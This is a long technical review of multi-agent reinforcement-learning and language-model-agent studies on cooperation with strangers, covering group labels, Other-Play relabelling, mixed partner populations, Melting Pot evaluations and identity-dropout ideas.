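In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that came to cooperate with one another in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without sharing any rewards. The agents could take the whole history of an episode into account. They played half of their episodes against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies, whose probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round were set at random. Nothing identified the partner, so an agent had to work out from the partner's moves which kind it was facing.

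The researchers trace this to three steps. An agent that faces varied partners learns to adapt to each one within an episode. A partner can then extort it by rewarding its concessions just enough to keep them coming, while taking the larger share. When two agents try to extort each other this way, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues reproduced each step separately by training an agent to adapt, training a second to exploit it, and then letting two such exploiters play each other.

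When agents were instead told at the start who their partner was, cooperation collapsed. If the partner played a fixed strategy, the agents received its exact probabilities, and if the partner was a learning agent, they received only a flag identifying it as one. Agents trained only with another learning agent also ended in mutual defection.

When the flag showed agents what kind of partner they faced, much as a group label might, the learning agents stopped cooperating with their own kind. A reward-maximizing agent never does worse for having more information if its partners' behaviour stays the same, but these partners were learning too, so the information changed what every agent learned. Weis and colleagues give a reason to hide partners' identities during training. But their experiment did not include arbitrary labels or partners from outside the training pool, so it does not show that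 the resulting cooperation would extend to a new group.

### New teammates in Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment with changing teams, in which 30 agents trained together to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes won. The training system drew new players from the 30 agents for each game, so an agent had many different teammates and played against former teammates.

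The draw was weighted towards players of similar skill, so that the result of a game stayed uncertain enough to learn from. The system also replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, which made the population more alike. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity among their method's limitations.

For the evaluation, the researchers drew both teams at random from the players being assessed. These included 40 people with experience of such games, who each played seven games with and against agents and other people. Nobody told them which players were agents, and they could not communicate with each other. The trained agents had a higher win rate than strong human players. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. No team of two people beat two agents in these tournaments, but teams of one person and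 one agent sometimes did, with an estimated 5 per cent chance of winning. In a separate study, two professional games testers who could talk to each other learned to beat a pair of agents consistently on one fixed map, but won only 25 per cent of games when the map changed every time.

Jaderberg and colleagues interpret the mixed teams' wins as a sign that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never met. That is reasonable, but a skilled agent can improve its team's chances while paying little attention to its partner. The researchers also did not train a comparable population in fixed teams, so they cannot say how much the changing teammates contributed.

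The game also leaves out most of what makes cooperation across groups difficult. Teammates win or lose together, so an agent gives up nothing by helping a human teammate. The two sides have red and blue bases, and every player can see which team it is on. This information remains just as useful when the teams are reshuffled. Training rewards an agent for playing well with any teammate and fighting every opponent, and the experiment does not show how the agent would treat a member of the other team in a game where both could gain.

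### Rotating teammates in a noisy game

In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) applied the same idea on a small scale to teammates that learned in different ways. They used a simulation in which two observers spot moving targets and two drones chase them. In their Rotating Policy Training, each of the four positions had three policies, each trained with a different learning algorithm, and the system picked one at random for each position in every episode. They compared this with ordinary independent training, in which four agents learned alongside the same partners throughout.

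The researchers then replaced one member of the team with a held-out policy trained with another algorithm. Teams from the rotating method scored 174.5 on average (standard deviation 180.3), and teams from ordinary training scored 129.4 (standard deviation 153.7). LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the difference is not statistically significant and that ordinary training matched the more complicated method. They attribute this to partners changing as they learn, which prevents even an agent with permanent teammates from settling into habits that suit only one version of them.

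The first conclusion is safer than the second. Standard deviations describe how much scores varied between episodes, and they can overlap heavily even when the averages differ. If the episodes were independent, a gap of 45 points would reach the usual 5 per cent significance threshold with about 106 episodes for each method. The paper does not give the number of test episodes, so the result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that rotation makes no difference.

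Rotation needed nine million training steps instead of three million because each policy was in use only a third of the time. The test was fairly easy for the rotating method, since the held-out policy had learned with a variant of an algorithm already in the training pool.

The agents had no group labels and no incentive to exploit a teammate, so the result concerns coordination with strangers rather than discrimination. But it weakens the general expectation that changing an agent's partners will reliably make it work better with new ones.

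### What fixed teams can achieve

Changing the teams may also have a drawback, because stable teams can help agents learn to cooperate. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided 30 agents into permanent teams whose members shared rewards equally. In each round, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma with a partner from its own team or another one. The agent could see its partner's team number but not the partner's individual identity. An agent that cooperated lost *c*, and its partner gained *b*.

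Suppose an agent has to decide before it knows whether the partner will be a teammate, which happens with probability ν. With a teammate, cooperating adds *b* − *c* to the pair's total, and the agent's half is (*b* − *c*)/2. With an outsider, it simply loses *c*. Cooperating pays on average if

ν(*b* − *c*)/2 ≥ (1 − ν)*c*, which simplifies to ν ≥ 2*c*/(*b* + *c*).

With five teams of six, an agent met a teammate a fifth of the time. If the cost is 1, the threshold is two thirds when the benefit is 2 and one third when the benefit is 5. A fifth is below both thresholds, so defection should be the better choice in both cases.

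The agents quickly learned to cooperate with teammates whether the benefit was 2 or 5. When it was 2, they defected against everyone else, basing cooperation on a group marker, the team number, which was all they could see of a partner. When it was 5, they cooperated with outsiders as well. This is surprising because an agent that can see the team number would do best to cooperate only with teammates. Radke and colleagues describe the outcome as an emergent convention. Another possible reason is that each agent learned from its team's average reward, so the reward it lost by cooperating was hard to detect among the results of five teammates.

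The result complicates the case for reshuffling, because agents with permanent, visible and meaningful labels cooperated across group boundaries in a social dilemma. Whether they did so depended on the size of the benefit. Agents without teams earned much less than agents in teams at the same benefit. However, the outsiders all came from teams that the agents had met throughout training. The researchers did not introduce a new team, swap the numbers or add held-out partners.

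Permanent teams also helped in Cleanup, a game in which six agents pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Two teams of three and three teams of two earned more than six individuals or a single team of six that shared everything. With the smaller teams, the six agents usually settled into four pickers and two cleaners, while the single team most often kept four agents cleaning. With three teams of two, one team free-rode on the others by picking apples and leaving them to clean.

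Roles like these may be harder to learn if an agent's teammates change every episode. Radke and colleagues did not test this, since all their teams were permanent. Baker observed that in the game Oasis, agents trained in fixed teams, two against one, controlled the food more consistently and earned more reward than agents trained with random stakes. But better teamwork in that game meant shutting out the third agent more effectively, so the third agent may have benefited when reshuffling weakened the pair.

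### The comparison that is missing

A direct test of team reshuffling would be to train some agents in fixed, labelled teams and others in reshuffled ones, then measure how both treat partners from other teams. Two searches of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such study, but they did not cover news or the wider web, so one may exist.

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is a related study that assigns learning agents to two arbitrary classes, A and B, and examines how they influence each other's opinions. When an agent receives a message, the model adds a fixed amount *b* to the agent's perceived agreement if the sender belongs to the same class, and subtracts *b* otherwise. A positive *b* makes agents more tolerant of their own class and less tolerant of the other. Because this bias is built into the model rather than learned, new teammates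 could not remove it.

Research on language-model agents has a similar gap. Chen reviews earlier studies in which labelled agents interact repeatedly, and reports that none separates the effect of the label from that of the agents' shared history or tests whether favouritism carries over to new members of a labelled group. In one of these studies, Lee switched label visibility on and off during 500-turn simulations and found that trust within a group was self-reinforcing. Lee did not vary whom the agents played with.

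The prisoner's dilemma used by Radke and colleagues would be a convenient starting point because it already records cooperation with teammates and outsiders separately. Researchers could redraw the teams for each episode in one condition, keep them fixed in another, and then introduce both sets of agents to a team they had not met. They would also need a third condition in which individuals keep their identifying numbers when they change teams, because if the numbers follow the teams, agents can still use them to tell who shares their reward. Setting the benefit of cooperation at 2 would be more informative than setting it at 5, because at 5 the agents in fixed teams already cooperated with outsiders, leaving little for reshuffling to improve.

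## Reinforcement-learning experiments that randomize or hide identity labels

Agents can learn to rely on a partner's identity even without being given colours or names. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. All three received the same reward, which was highest when each landmark had an agent close by and no agents had collided. Each agent observed a list of 14 numbers, including the positions of the landmarks and of the other two agents. The other agents always appeared in the same order, so their place in the list worked as an identity label.

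Each agent came to favour one landmark. In the 48 per cent of episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks, the third agent took the same one 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then paired each trained agent with two partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. With the third agent, the team covered all three landmarks in 78 per cent of episodes when its favourite was free, but in only 5 and 2 per cent when one of the other two was. The first agent had been more flexible in training, taking one landmark 74 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. When those landmarks were free, it succeeded in 65 and 42 per cent of episodes respectively.

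Matiisen and colleagues tried three remedies, with five training runs for each:

- Shuffling the order of the agents in every episode, so that a slot no longer referred to the same partner, gave similar success rates with familiar and unfamiliar partners.
- Using one shared network for all three agents made them much worse with each other but better with the unfamiliar partners.
- Training an ensemble, meaning several alternative policies for each position, improved results with familiar partners but left the gap with unfamiliar ones.

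The ensemble's members had all learned the task in the same way, and probably none behaved like a partner that never leaves its spot. Shuffling worked without adding new kinds of partners because it made fixed assumptions about a slot useless, so an agent had to watch where the others were going. The researchers could predict a partner's final landmark from the first hidden layer of a shuffled agent's network with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

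This is the most direct evidence that randomizing an identity cue can help agents work with strangers. But the slots identified individuals rather than groups. An agent that went to an occupied landmark also lowered its own reward, so its failure came from clashing habits rather than a refusal to help.

### How Other-Play works

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) turned label randomization into a general training method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Zero-shot coordination means working well with an independently trained partner at the first meeting.

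A simple example is a game with ten levers, in which two players each choose a lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine, but another pair will probably settle on a different one. Two agents from separate pairs have a one in nine chance of matching, so they average 0.11 points. Without labels, only the tenth lever can be told apart from the others, so agents that haven't trained together do best by choosing it and earning 0.9.

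Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Training then goes as follows:

1. Before each episode, the system draws a random relabelling for each agent separately.
2. Each agent observes the game through its own relabelling, so what one agent sees as red may look blue to the other.
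3. The system translates each agent's actions back into the game's real labels.
4. Both agents receive the shared reward, and the learning algorithm updates the policy as it would in self-play.

In self-play, the algorithm looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected reward *J*(π¹, π²). In Other-Play, it maximizes the average of *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) over all relabellings φ, where φ(π²) is the partner's policy with its labels changed. Always pulling the third lever earns 1 in self-play but an average of one ninth in Other-Play, because the partner's "third lever" may be any of the nine. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so always pulling it still earns 0.9.

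### Results with artificial partners and with people

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players exchange limited hints about colour and rank and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to relabel them.

The researchers added Other-Play to an existing self-play method called SAD, with and without an extra task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable. They trained twelve agents in each condition and paired them with each other.

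| Training | Score with training partner | Score with independently trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, prediction task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely worsened the agents' results with their own partners and greatly improved their results with others. But the prediction task alone did slightly better than Other-Play alone, even though it randomizes no labels. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prediction task encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards and so rely less on private codes.

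The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its success with new artificial partners was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

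### What relabelling leaves behind

Some private conventions survive Other-Play. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Permuting the colours doesn't break this convention, because the hint means the same thing whichever colour the agent names. A rule of cooperating with one's own colour can survive label randomization in the same way.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a deeper problem with Other-Play, which can have several equally good solutions that don't work together. In their example, two players choose between two levers twice, earning 1 point for a match and losing 1 for a mismatch, and each sees the other's first choice. At first they can only guess. If they happen to match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both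 switching. Either rule earns half a point on average, since the players match in the first round half the time. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose half a point on average, because they always mismatch after a first-round match.

Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by having every developer rank the candidate policies with the same scoring function and keep the top one. They proved that this solves the problem as Hu and colleagues framed it, but found the solution unsatisfactory. The scoring function can itself be arbitrary, and developers who can agree on one have in effect agreed on a convention in advance.

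Other-Play also requires the symmetries as input, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding them is computationally hard. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) instead have agents learn transformations that turn one high-scoring policy into another, including some that are not exact symmetries of the game. Using a different base algorithm from the one Hu and colleagues used, they found that agents given Hanabi's colour symmetries averaged 8.61 with independently trained partners, while agents that learned their own transformations averaged 21.64.

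The same method was much less successful in Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen. Average scores with independently trained partners rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but scores with the agents' own training partners fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two therefore narrowed mostly because agents did worse with their training partners.

Muglich and colleagues also tried to remove the dependence on colour after training, by averaging each policy over all 120 relabellings of the colours. For ordinary self-play agents, the median score with independently trained partners rose only from 0.12 to 0.14, because these agents had never learned to coordinate without relying on colour.

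Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied similar problems in language-model agents without training them. In one game, an agent could signal which of two animals it saw by switching a light on or off, or pay to show its partner the animal directly. Many agents used the light although they had not agreed on what it meant, and some changed their behaviour when the researchers replaced its two states with red and blue. When instructed to avoid arbitrary conventions, the agents consistently chose the safe option of showing the animal. In other games, the same instruction made them too cautious to form a useful convention as they played.

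### Other-Play and group favouritism

None of these studies tested whether an agent favours one group. Other-Play assumes that all players share one reward and that the partner is also trying to coordinate with a stranger. In Hanabi, colours mark the cards, not the players. The experiments therefore removed private meanings attached to colours, but they did not pair agents with partners marked by colour.

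Applying the method to group markers would also require care in deciding what counts as a symmetry. In the boat race of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, purple and teal are interchangeable under the rules. But if most purple rowers in the training population cooperate and most teal ones don't, swapping the colours changes whom the agent should choose. A developer could still swap them at random in each episode, but this would change the training population rather than use an existing symmetry.

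### Identity inputs in shared networks

Many multi-agent systems use parameter sharing, in which one network controls every agent. This makes learning more efficient but can make the agents behave too much alike. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) therefore adds to each agent's observations a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the agent. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this "agent indication" and explains that it lets a single network learn different behavior for each agent.

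An agent-identity input indicates which agent the network is controlling, whereas a group marker gives information about a partner. Removing the identity input would not stop the agent from seeing a partner's colour, and it might remove information the agent needs. For example, *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) uses identities to work out which agents have similar rewards and observations and can therefore share a network.

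In an experiment by Matiisen and colleagues, three agents shared a network whose 14 observations included no label for the agent itself, which gives some idea of what happens without identity inputs. The agents could no longer divide the landmarks by habit, so they performed worse together but adapted better to unfamiliar partners.

*Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022) compared agents that could see their teammates' capabilities with agents that could not. In one game, four predators with different strengths had to combine forces to catch prey. Agents that could see capabilities did better in new combinations of familiar predators. When some predators also had strengths that had never appeared in training, agents that could not see capabilities did slightly better. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the agents that could see capabilities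 had not really learned what the values meant, so unfamiliar values acted as noise. In the harder StarCraft II tasks, information about unit types made little difference.

An unfamiliar group label might confuse an agent in the same way, which is a reason to hide labels when the agent will meet new groups. But capabilities are not markers, because they directly affect what a teammate can do. The researchers also hid capabilities throughout training instead of in a random share of episodes.

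*MaskMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to imitate recorded expert play in StarCraft II. During training, it randomly hid information about whole units so that the model would cope when it could see only part of the battlefield. The model then shared a team with another policy that won 41 per cent of games by itself. The team won 62.5 per cent when the model controlled a quarter of the units and about 80 per cent when it controlled half. Replacing weak players with stronger ones would raise the win rate in any case, so these figures are only modest evidence of cooperation with unfamiliar teammates. Hiding a whole unit also removes its position and health, whereas identity dropout would hide only the partner's label.

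A single search of research preprints found no experiment that trained agents with identity dropout and then measured cooperation with new partners, but a search this limited may well have missed one. For now, the case for identity dropout rests on these related methods. One argument against it is that an agent still gains from using a label whenever it can see one.

### Proxies and adversarial removal

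Hiding the label avoids that difficulty but leaves proxies for group membership, and research on algorithmic fairness shows that networks easily learn these. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained classifiers on the text of tweets, without information about the writers, for tasks such as predicting sentiment. A separate classifier could still recover attributes such as the writer's race, gender or age from the original classifiers' internal representations, because word choice is related to these attributes. This doesn't prove that the original classifiers used the attributes in their predictions, only that the information was available to them.

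Adversarial removal tries to erase such information from the main network's internal representation. Developers train a second network, the adversary, to predict the hidden attribute from that representation. They then train the main network to do its own task well while making the adversary fail. For a game-playing agent, the objective could be its reward minus λ times the adversary's success, where λ sets how much reward the developer will give up to hide the attribute. If the adversary does no better than chance, the attribute appears to be gone.

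Elazar and Goldberg found that adversarial training often failed to remove sensitive attributes from a network's representations. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations recovered the attributes substantially better than chance, because the main network had learned to defeat one particular adversary. They therefore warn against relying on adversarial training to make a representation independent of a sensitive attribute. Developers who use it should at least train a new classifier afterwards, as Matiisen and colleagues trained a new output neuron to find out what their agents' hidden layers contained.

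Even perfect adversarial removal of a marker could be harmful when the marker is correlated with conduct. In the boat race population with nine purple cooperators and one teal one, if an agent correctly identifies a cooperator from its rowing, an adversary could infer the rower's colour from that judgement with 90 per cent accuracy. Training would then push the agent to discard information about who cooperates. This conflict disappears in a balanced population, where cooperation is unrelated to colour, but removal is also least needed there.

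### Coordination without a cost

Together, these experiments are good evidence that agents trained with fixed partners attach private meanings to arbitrary features, and that randomizing those features during training can help them work with strangers. The evidence is strongest for Hanabi, where the benefit extended to human partners, and weaker for Overcooked V2, where agents lost most of their score with familiar partners.

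In all these reinforcement-learning games, however, teammates shared a reward. None of the experiments gave agents a group of their own and a reason to take advantage of another group, so they don't show whether randomizing or hiding labels would make an agent cooperate across groups when doing so lowers its own reward.

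## Training with mixed populations of artificial partners

Mixed-population training varies how an agent's partners behave without changing their labels. A developer first builds a pool of partners that behave differently, for instance by training them from different random starting points or with different rewards. The developer then freezes their policies and trains a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. The new agent learns a best response, meaning the policy that earns the highest average reward with that pool. Finally, the developer tests the agent with partners held out of training.

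If the partners differ enough, no fixed strategy suits all of them, and the agent benefits from working out during the episode what kind of partner it has. An agent that can do this has less need to rely on group markers. But whether it cooperates depends on the game and on how its partners respond to it.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test of how agents perform with unfamiliar partners. The test separates a game's physical world, called the substrate, from the background population, a set of pre-trained bots that play in it. Developers may train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but never with the bots. The test then mixes the developer's agents, called the focal population, with the bots. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber bots, which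 usually tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, bots outnumber focal agents, and a newcomer may have to learn the majority's conventions.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) compares this mixing to people from many cultures immigrating to the same place. The two populations differ in their training and habits, but the protocol gives them no group labels, so it tests cooperation with strangers rather than with partners visibly marked as outsiders. The main score is the focal agents' average reward and excludes the bots' rewards.

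In the first experiments, agents learned alongside one another in each of 21 substrates, without a deliberately varied pool of partners. Many did well with their training partners but poorly with the bots. In a stag hunt, some agents trained to maximize the whole group's reward did about as well as selfish agents during training, but much worse in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random. The bots also earned more on average alongside these agents, which the main score does not count.

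### Partners with different values

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built a varied pool by giving bots different social preferences. In psychology, social value orientation describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. The researchers represent it as an angle θ. If an agent earns *r* and the other players earn an average of *r̄*, the agent's training reward is

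*r* cos θ + *r̄* sin θ

At 0°, the agent's training reward depends only on its own earnings. A positive angle increases the reward when others earn more, and a negative angle reduces it. If an agent earns 3 points and its partner earns 5, the agent's reward is 3 at 0°, about 5.6 at 75° and about 1.6 at −15°.

For each of three two-player games, the researchers trained four bots with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. The games were a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and cooperating means swerving. A driver who goes straight earns 5 if the other swerves and nothing if both go straight, while a driver who swerves earns 3 if the other swerves too and 2 otherwise. The researchers then froze the bots and trained a new, selfish agent against bots drawn at random from the four. For comparison, they trained other agents against bots that had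 all learned from their own rewards alone.

The held-out partners came from Melting Pot. They included unconditional cooperators and defectors, players that copied their partner's last move, and players that stopped cooperating for good after one or two defections. Madhushani and colleagues do not describe any of them as having group labels.

The same procedure produced very different behaviour in the three games:

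- In the stag hunt, the agent trained with the varied pool tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The comparison agent had met only selfish bots that defected, and it always defected.
- In Chicken, the agent trained with the varied pool tended to swerve for defectors and go straight against cooperators. If a partner swerves with probability *p*, swerving earns 2 + *p* and going straight earns 5*p*, so swerving is better only when *p* is below one half.
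- In the prisoner's dilemma, every agent defected against everybody.

In Chicken, an agent that responds to conduct rather than colour may treat the most cooperative partners worst. It would pass a test for discrimination, but its behaviour would hardly count as cooperation.

The table gives the agents' average scores with held-out partners, on a scale where 0 is the worst agent's score in each scenario and 1 is the best agent's. Two of the pools also contained earlier versions of each bot, saved during its training. The last game has five players, who eat mushrooms that reward either the eater or the other players.

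| Game | Varied values | Varied values, with earlier versions | Selfish bots | Selfish bots, with earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.783 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.612 | 0.846 |

Training with partners whose values varied gave the best score only in the stag hunt, and by just 0.02. The runner-up there never cooperated. Hunting hare earns 2 points whatever the partner does, and many of the test partners defected at least some of the time, so an agent lost few points by always hunting hare. A good score with strangers is therefore poor evidence that an agent cooperates with them. In the mushroom game, training with less skilled partners helped more than training with partners who had different values.

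### Partners that respond to how they are treated

The varied pool failed in the prisoner's dilemma because its bots had learned to cooperate or defect regardless of what the other player did, so the agent had no reason to cooperate.

Weis and colleagues used a different pool of partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where their agents learned to cooperate when nothing identified their partners. The fixed partners in this pool responded to the previous round, each with its own random probabilities. In every round, a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2. Suppose, as a simplification, that a partner cooperates with probability *p* if the agent has just cooperated and *q* if it has just defected. By cooperating, the agent then loses 1 point now and gets, on average, 2(*p* − *q*) more points in the next round, so it gains overall when *p* − *q* is above one half.

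Against a bot that ignores the agent's moves, *p* equals *q* and defection is the best reply. If *p* and *q* are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, only one partner in eight responds strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Most of the fixed partners therefore gave the agent no reason to cooperate. Training with them taught it to adapt, which mattered when it met agents that were also learning.

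Early in training, these agents began an episode by trying to extort one another, then cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected when the partner's moves showed it was a fixed player unlikely to return cooperation. Their cooperation depends on the partner's ability to reward and punish. If members of one group cooperated unconditionally, such an agent would do best by exploiting them, earning 2 points a round instead of 1, even if it could not see their group.

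The cooperation was also not always stable. Weis and colleagues trained agents with two learning algorithms, and both kinds came to cooperate in the mixed pool. In a separate experiment, they paired agents that had already learned to extort others. Those trained with A2C, a standard algorithm, first moved towards cooperation but in some runs later fell back into mutual defection. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

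### When agents keep track of their partners

An agent needs memory to learn about a partner during an episode, but training must also give it a reason to use that memory. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents with memory in Overcooked, where two cooks share the reward for every soup they serve. The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and how quickly they could serve. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do, so it got more reward if it knew what the partner was good at. The paper describes no group labels, and neither cook could gain at the other's expense.

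To find out what the agents remembered, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the partner's speed from the agent's memory. The classifier became more accurate over the episode as the agent saw more of the partner. Its accuracy was highest for agents that trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs. It was much lower for agents that trained with the same variety but could not assign jobs, and lower even than for agents that trained with a single partner.

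An agent with only one training partner had no need to tell partners apart, so the classifier may partly have detected traces of what had happened in the game. The agents' behaviour is stronger evidence. Those trained with varied partners tended to give each new partner the job that partner did faster. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one with the opposite strengths. The agent changed the partner's job, and soup production recovered.

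Hiding a marker therefore won't necessarily make an agent pay attention to conduct instead. The agent also needs to face a decision where the best choice depends on what its partner is like, as in a stag hunt or when choosing rowers in the boat race. In a prisoner's dilemma with partners that never respond, defecting is always best, so an agent trained on that game without labels may ignore both colour and conduct.

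Even when a partner's conduct matters, training may produce an agent that relies on something simpler. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters, using a code that is her own. Bob gains 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, and scores nothing if he passes. He learns the right answer after each of 16 rounds.

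Guessing blindly loses half a point on average, so a Bob who never learns codes does best by passing every time. If Alice uses a different letter for each number and always plays, a Bob who remembers needs to pass at most three times, because he can infer the fourth letter by elimination, and he can score at least 13. But when the researchers trained a single agent against all the Alices, it adapted less well as the pool grew and settled on a fixed policy.

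Ni and colleagues had more success when they sorted the partners into clusters and trained a specialist for each one. During play, their agent infers the partner's intentions and picks the specialist that fits. To measure how similar two pairs of agents are, the researchers swap the pairs' members and divide the total score of the mixed pairs by that of the original pairs. If both original pairs score 20 and both mixed pairs score 10, the similarity is 0.5. The method also outperformed a single agent in Overcooked. The clusters are groups based on how partners play rather than on a visible label. All players shared one reward, so the result is about coordination.

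### How contestants recognized their own agents

A 2023 contest opened Melting Pot to outside developers. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 held-out scenarios in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and Clean Up. Eight teams scored higher than the best existing baseline. Teams could use any method, including hand-written rules, so the ranking does not test mixed-population training.

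The high scores don't necessarily reflect better cooperation either. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated each entry's chance of doing well when a scenario required a particular social ability, such as reciprocity, and when it did not. The leading entries did especially well in scenarios that required none of these abilities, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The estimates are uncertain because some abilities mattered in only a few scenarios, but they are consistent with the winning entry's use of hand-written policies tailored to each game.

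Several teams went further and gave their agents ways to recognize each other. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the top-six team Marlshmallows had its agents identify each other in a territory game by turning and firing a beam in a set sequence at the start. They treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a stranger, then broke through walls to take strangers' territory and attacked strangers within reach. Another top-six team, rookie, planned to have its agents turn an unpopular colour in a berry-growing game so that they could spare one another. This failed because the team had confused the codes for red and blue. In the prisoner's dilemma, rookie wanted its agents to cooperate with each other and to cooperate less with everyone else, or even defect.

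The developers created group markers in a contest meant to promote cooperation with strangers, and the scoring gave them a reason to. Suppose two focal agents take 6 points from a stranger but waste 2 of them in the fight. Each agent gains 2 points, which raises their score, but the three players together lose 2. Leibo and colleagues had already proposed measuring the background bots' rewards as a secondary check, which would expose this kind of gain.

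The 2024 NeurIPS Concordia Contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), also placed agents in unfamiliar situations, but its agents were built on language models. The agents had to work out through interaction what counted as cooperation.

### Choosing the pool

Developers also have to decide how many exploiters to include. Agents trained with none may be as easy to exploit as those in the first Melting Pot experiments, while agents trained with too many may cooperate with nobody. The right balance depends on how long partners stay together.

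In the stag hunt of Madhushani and colleagues, two cooperators earn 4 each, a lone cooperator earns nothing and a defector earns 2. Suppose a share *c* of the pool always cooperates and the rest always defect, and the agent meets each partner *n* times. Always defecting earns 2*n*. Cooperating once and then copying the partner earns 4*n* with a cooperator and 2(*n* − 1) with a defector, so on average it earns more than always defecting when *c* is above 1/(*n* + 1). If partners meet only once, more than half of the pool must cooperate, but if they meet nine times, anything over a tenth is enough. Longer episodes can therefore make an agent more willing to start by cooperating with strangers, even in a pool with many defectors.

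If the partners carry labels, the developer has to give every label the same mix of behaviours, because a label can still predict how a partner will behave even when the partners' behaviour varies. For example, if there are five kinds of behaviour and the labels are two colours, the agent would train with ten kinds of partner in equal numbers. The developer could then test the agent with partners labelled in a new colour, such as orange, that behave in the same five ways, to see whether it cooperates with them as readily.

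## Experiments with labelled language-model agents

Researchers who study agents built on language models usually take a model that a company has already trained and change only its prompt, the text that describes the situation to it. They may show the agents each other's groups, hide them or swap them. These experiments show which cues a trained model uses, and so what training would have to change. Because the model itself stays the same, they can't show whether reshuffling teams or randomizing labels during training would work.

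### Factions among agents with a shared goal

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of openly available models, such as Gemma and Qwen. In one game, Leader Election, every agent voted for a leader each round, and the group succeeded if one candidate won at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In another, Exclusion, the agents voted on whom to remove until only a few were left, and each removal required about two thirds of the votes. In every round, each agent sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. All the agents won or lost together, and none gained by supporting its own family.

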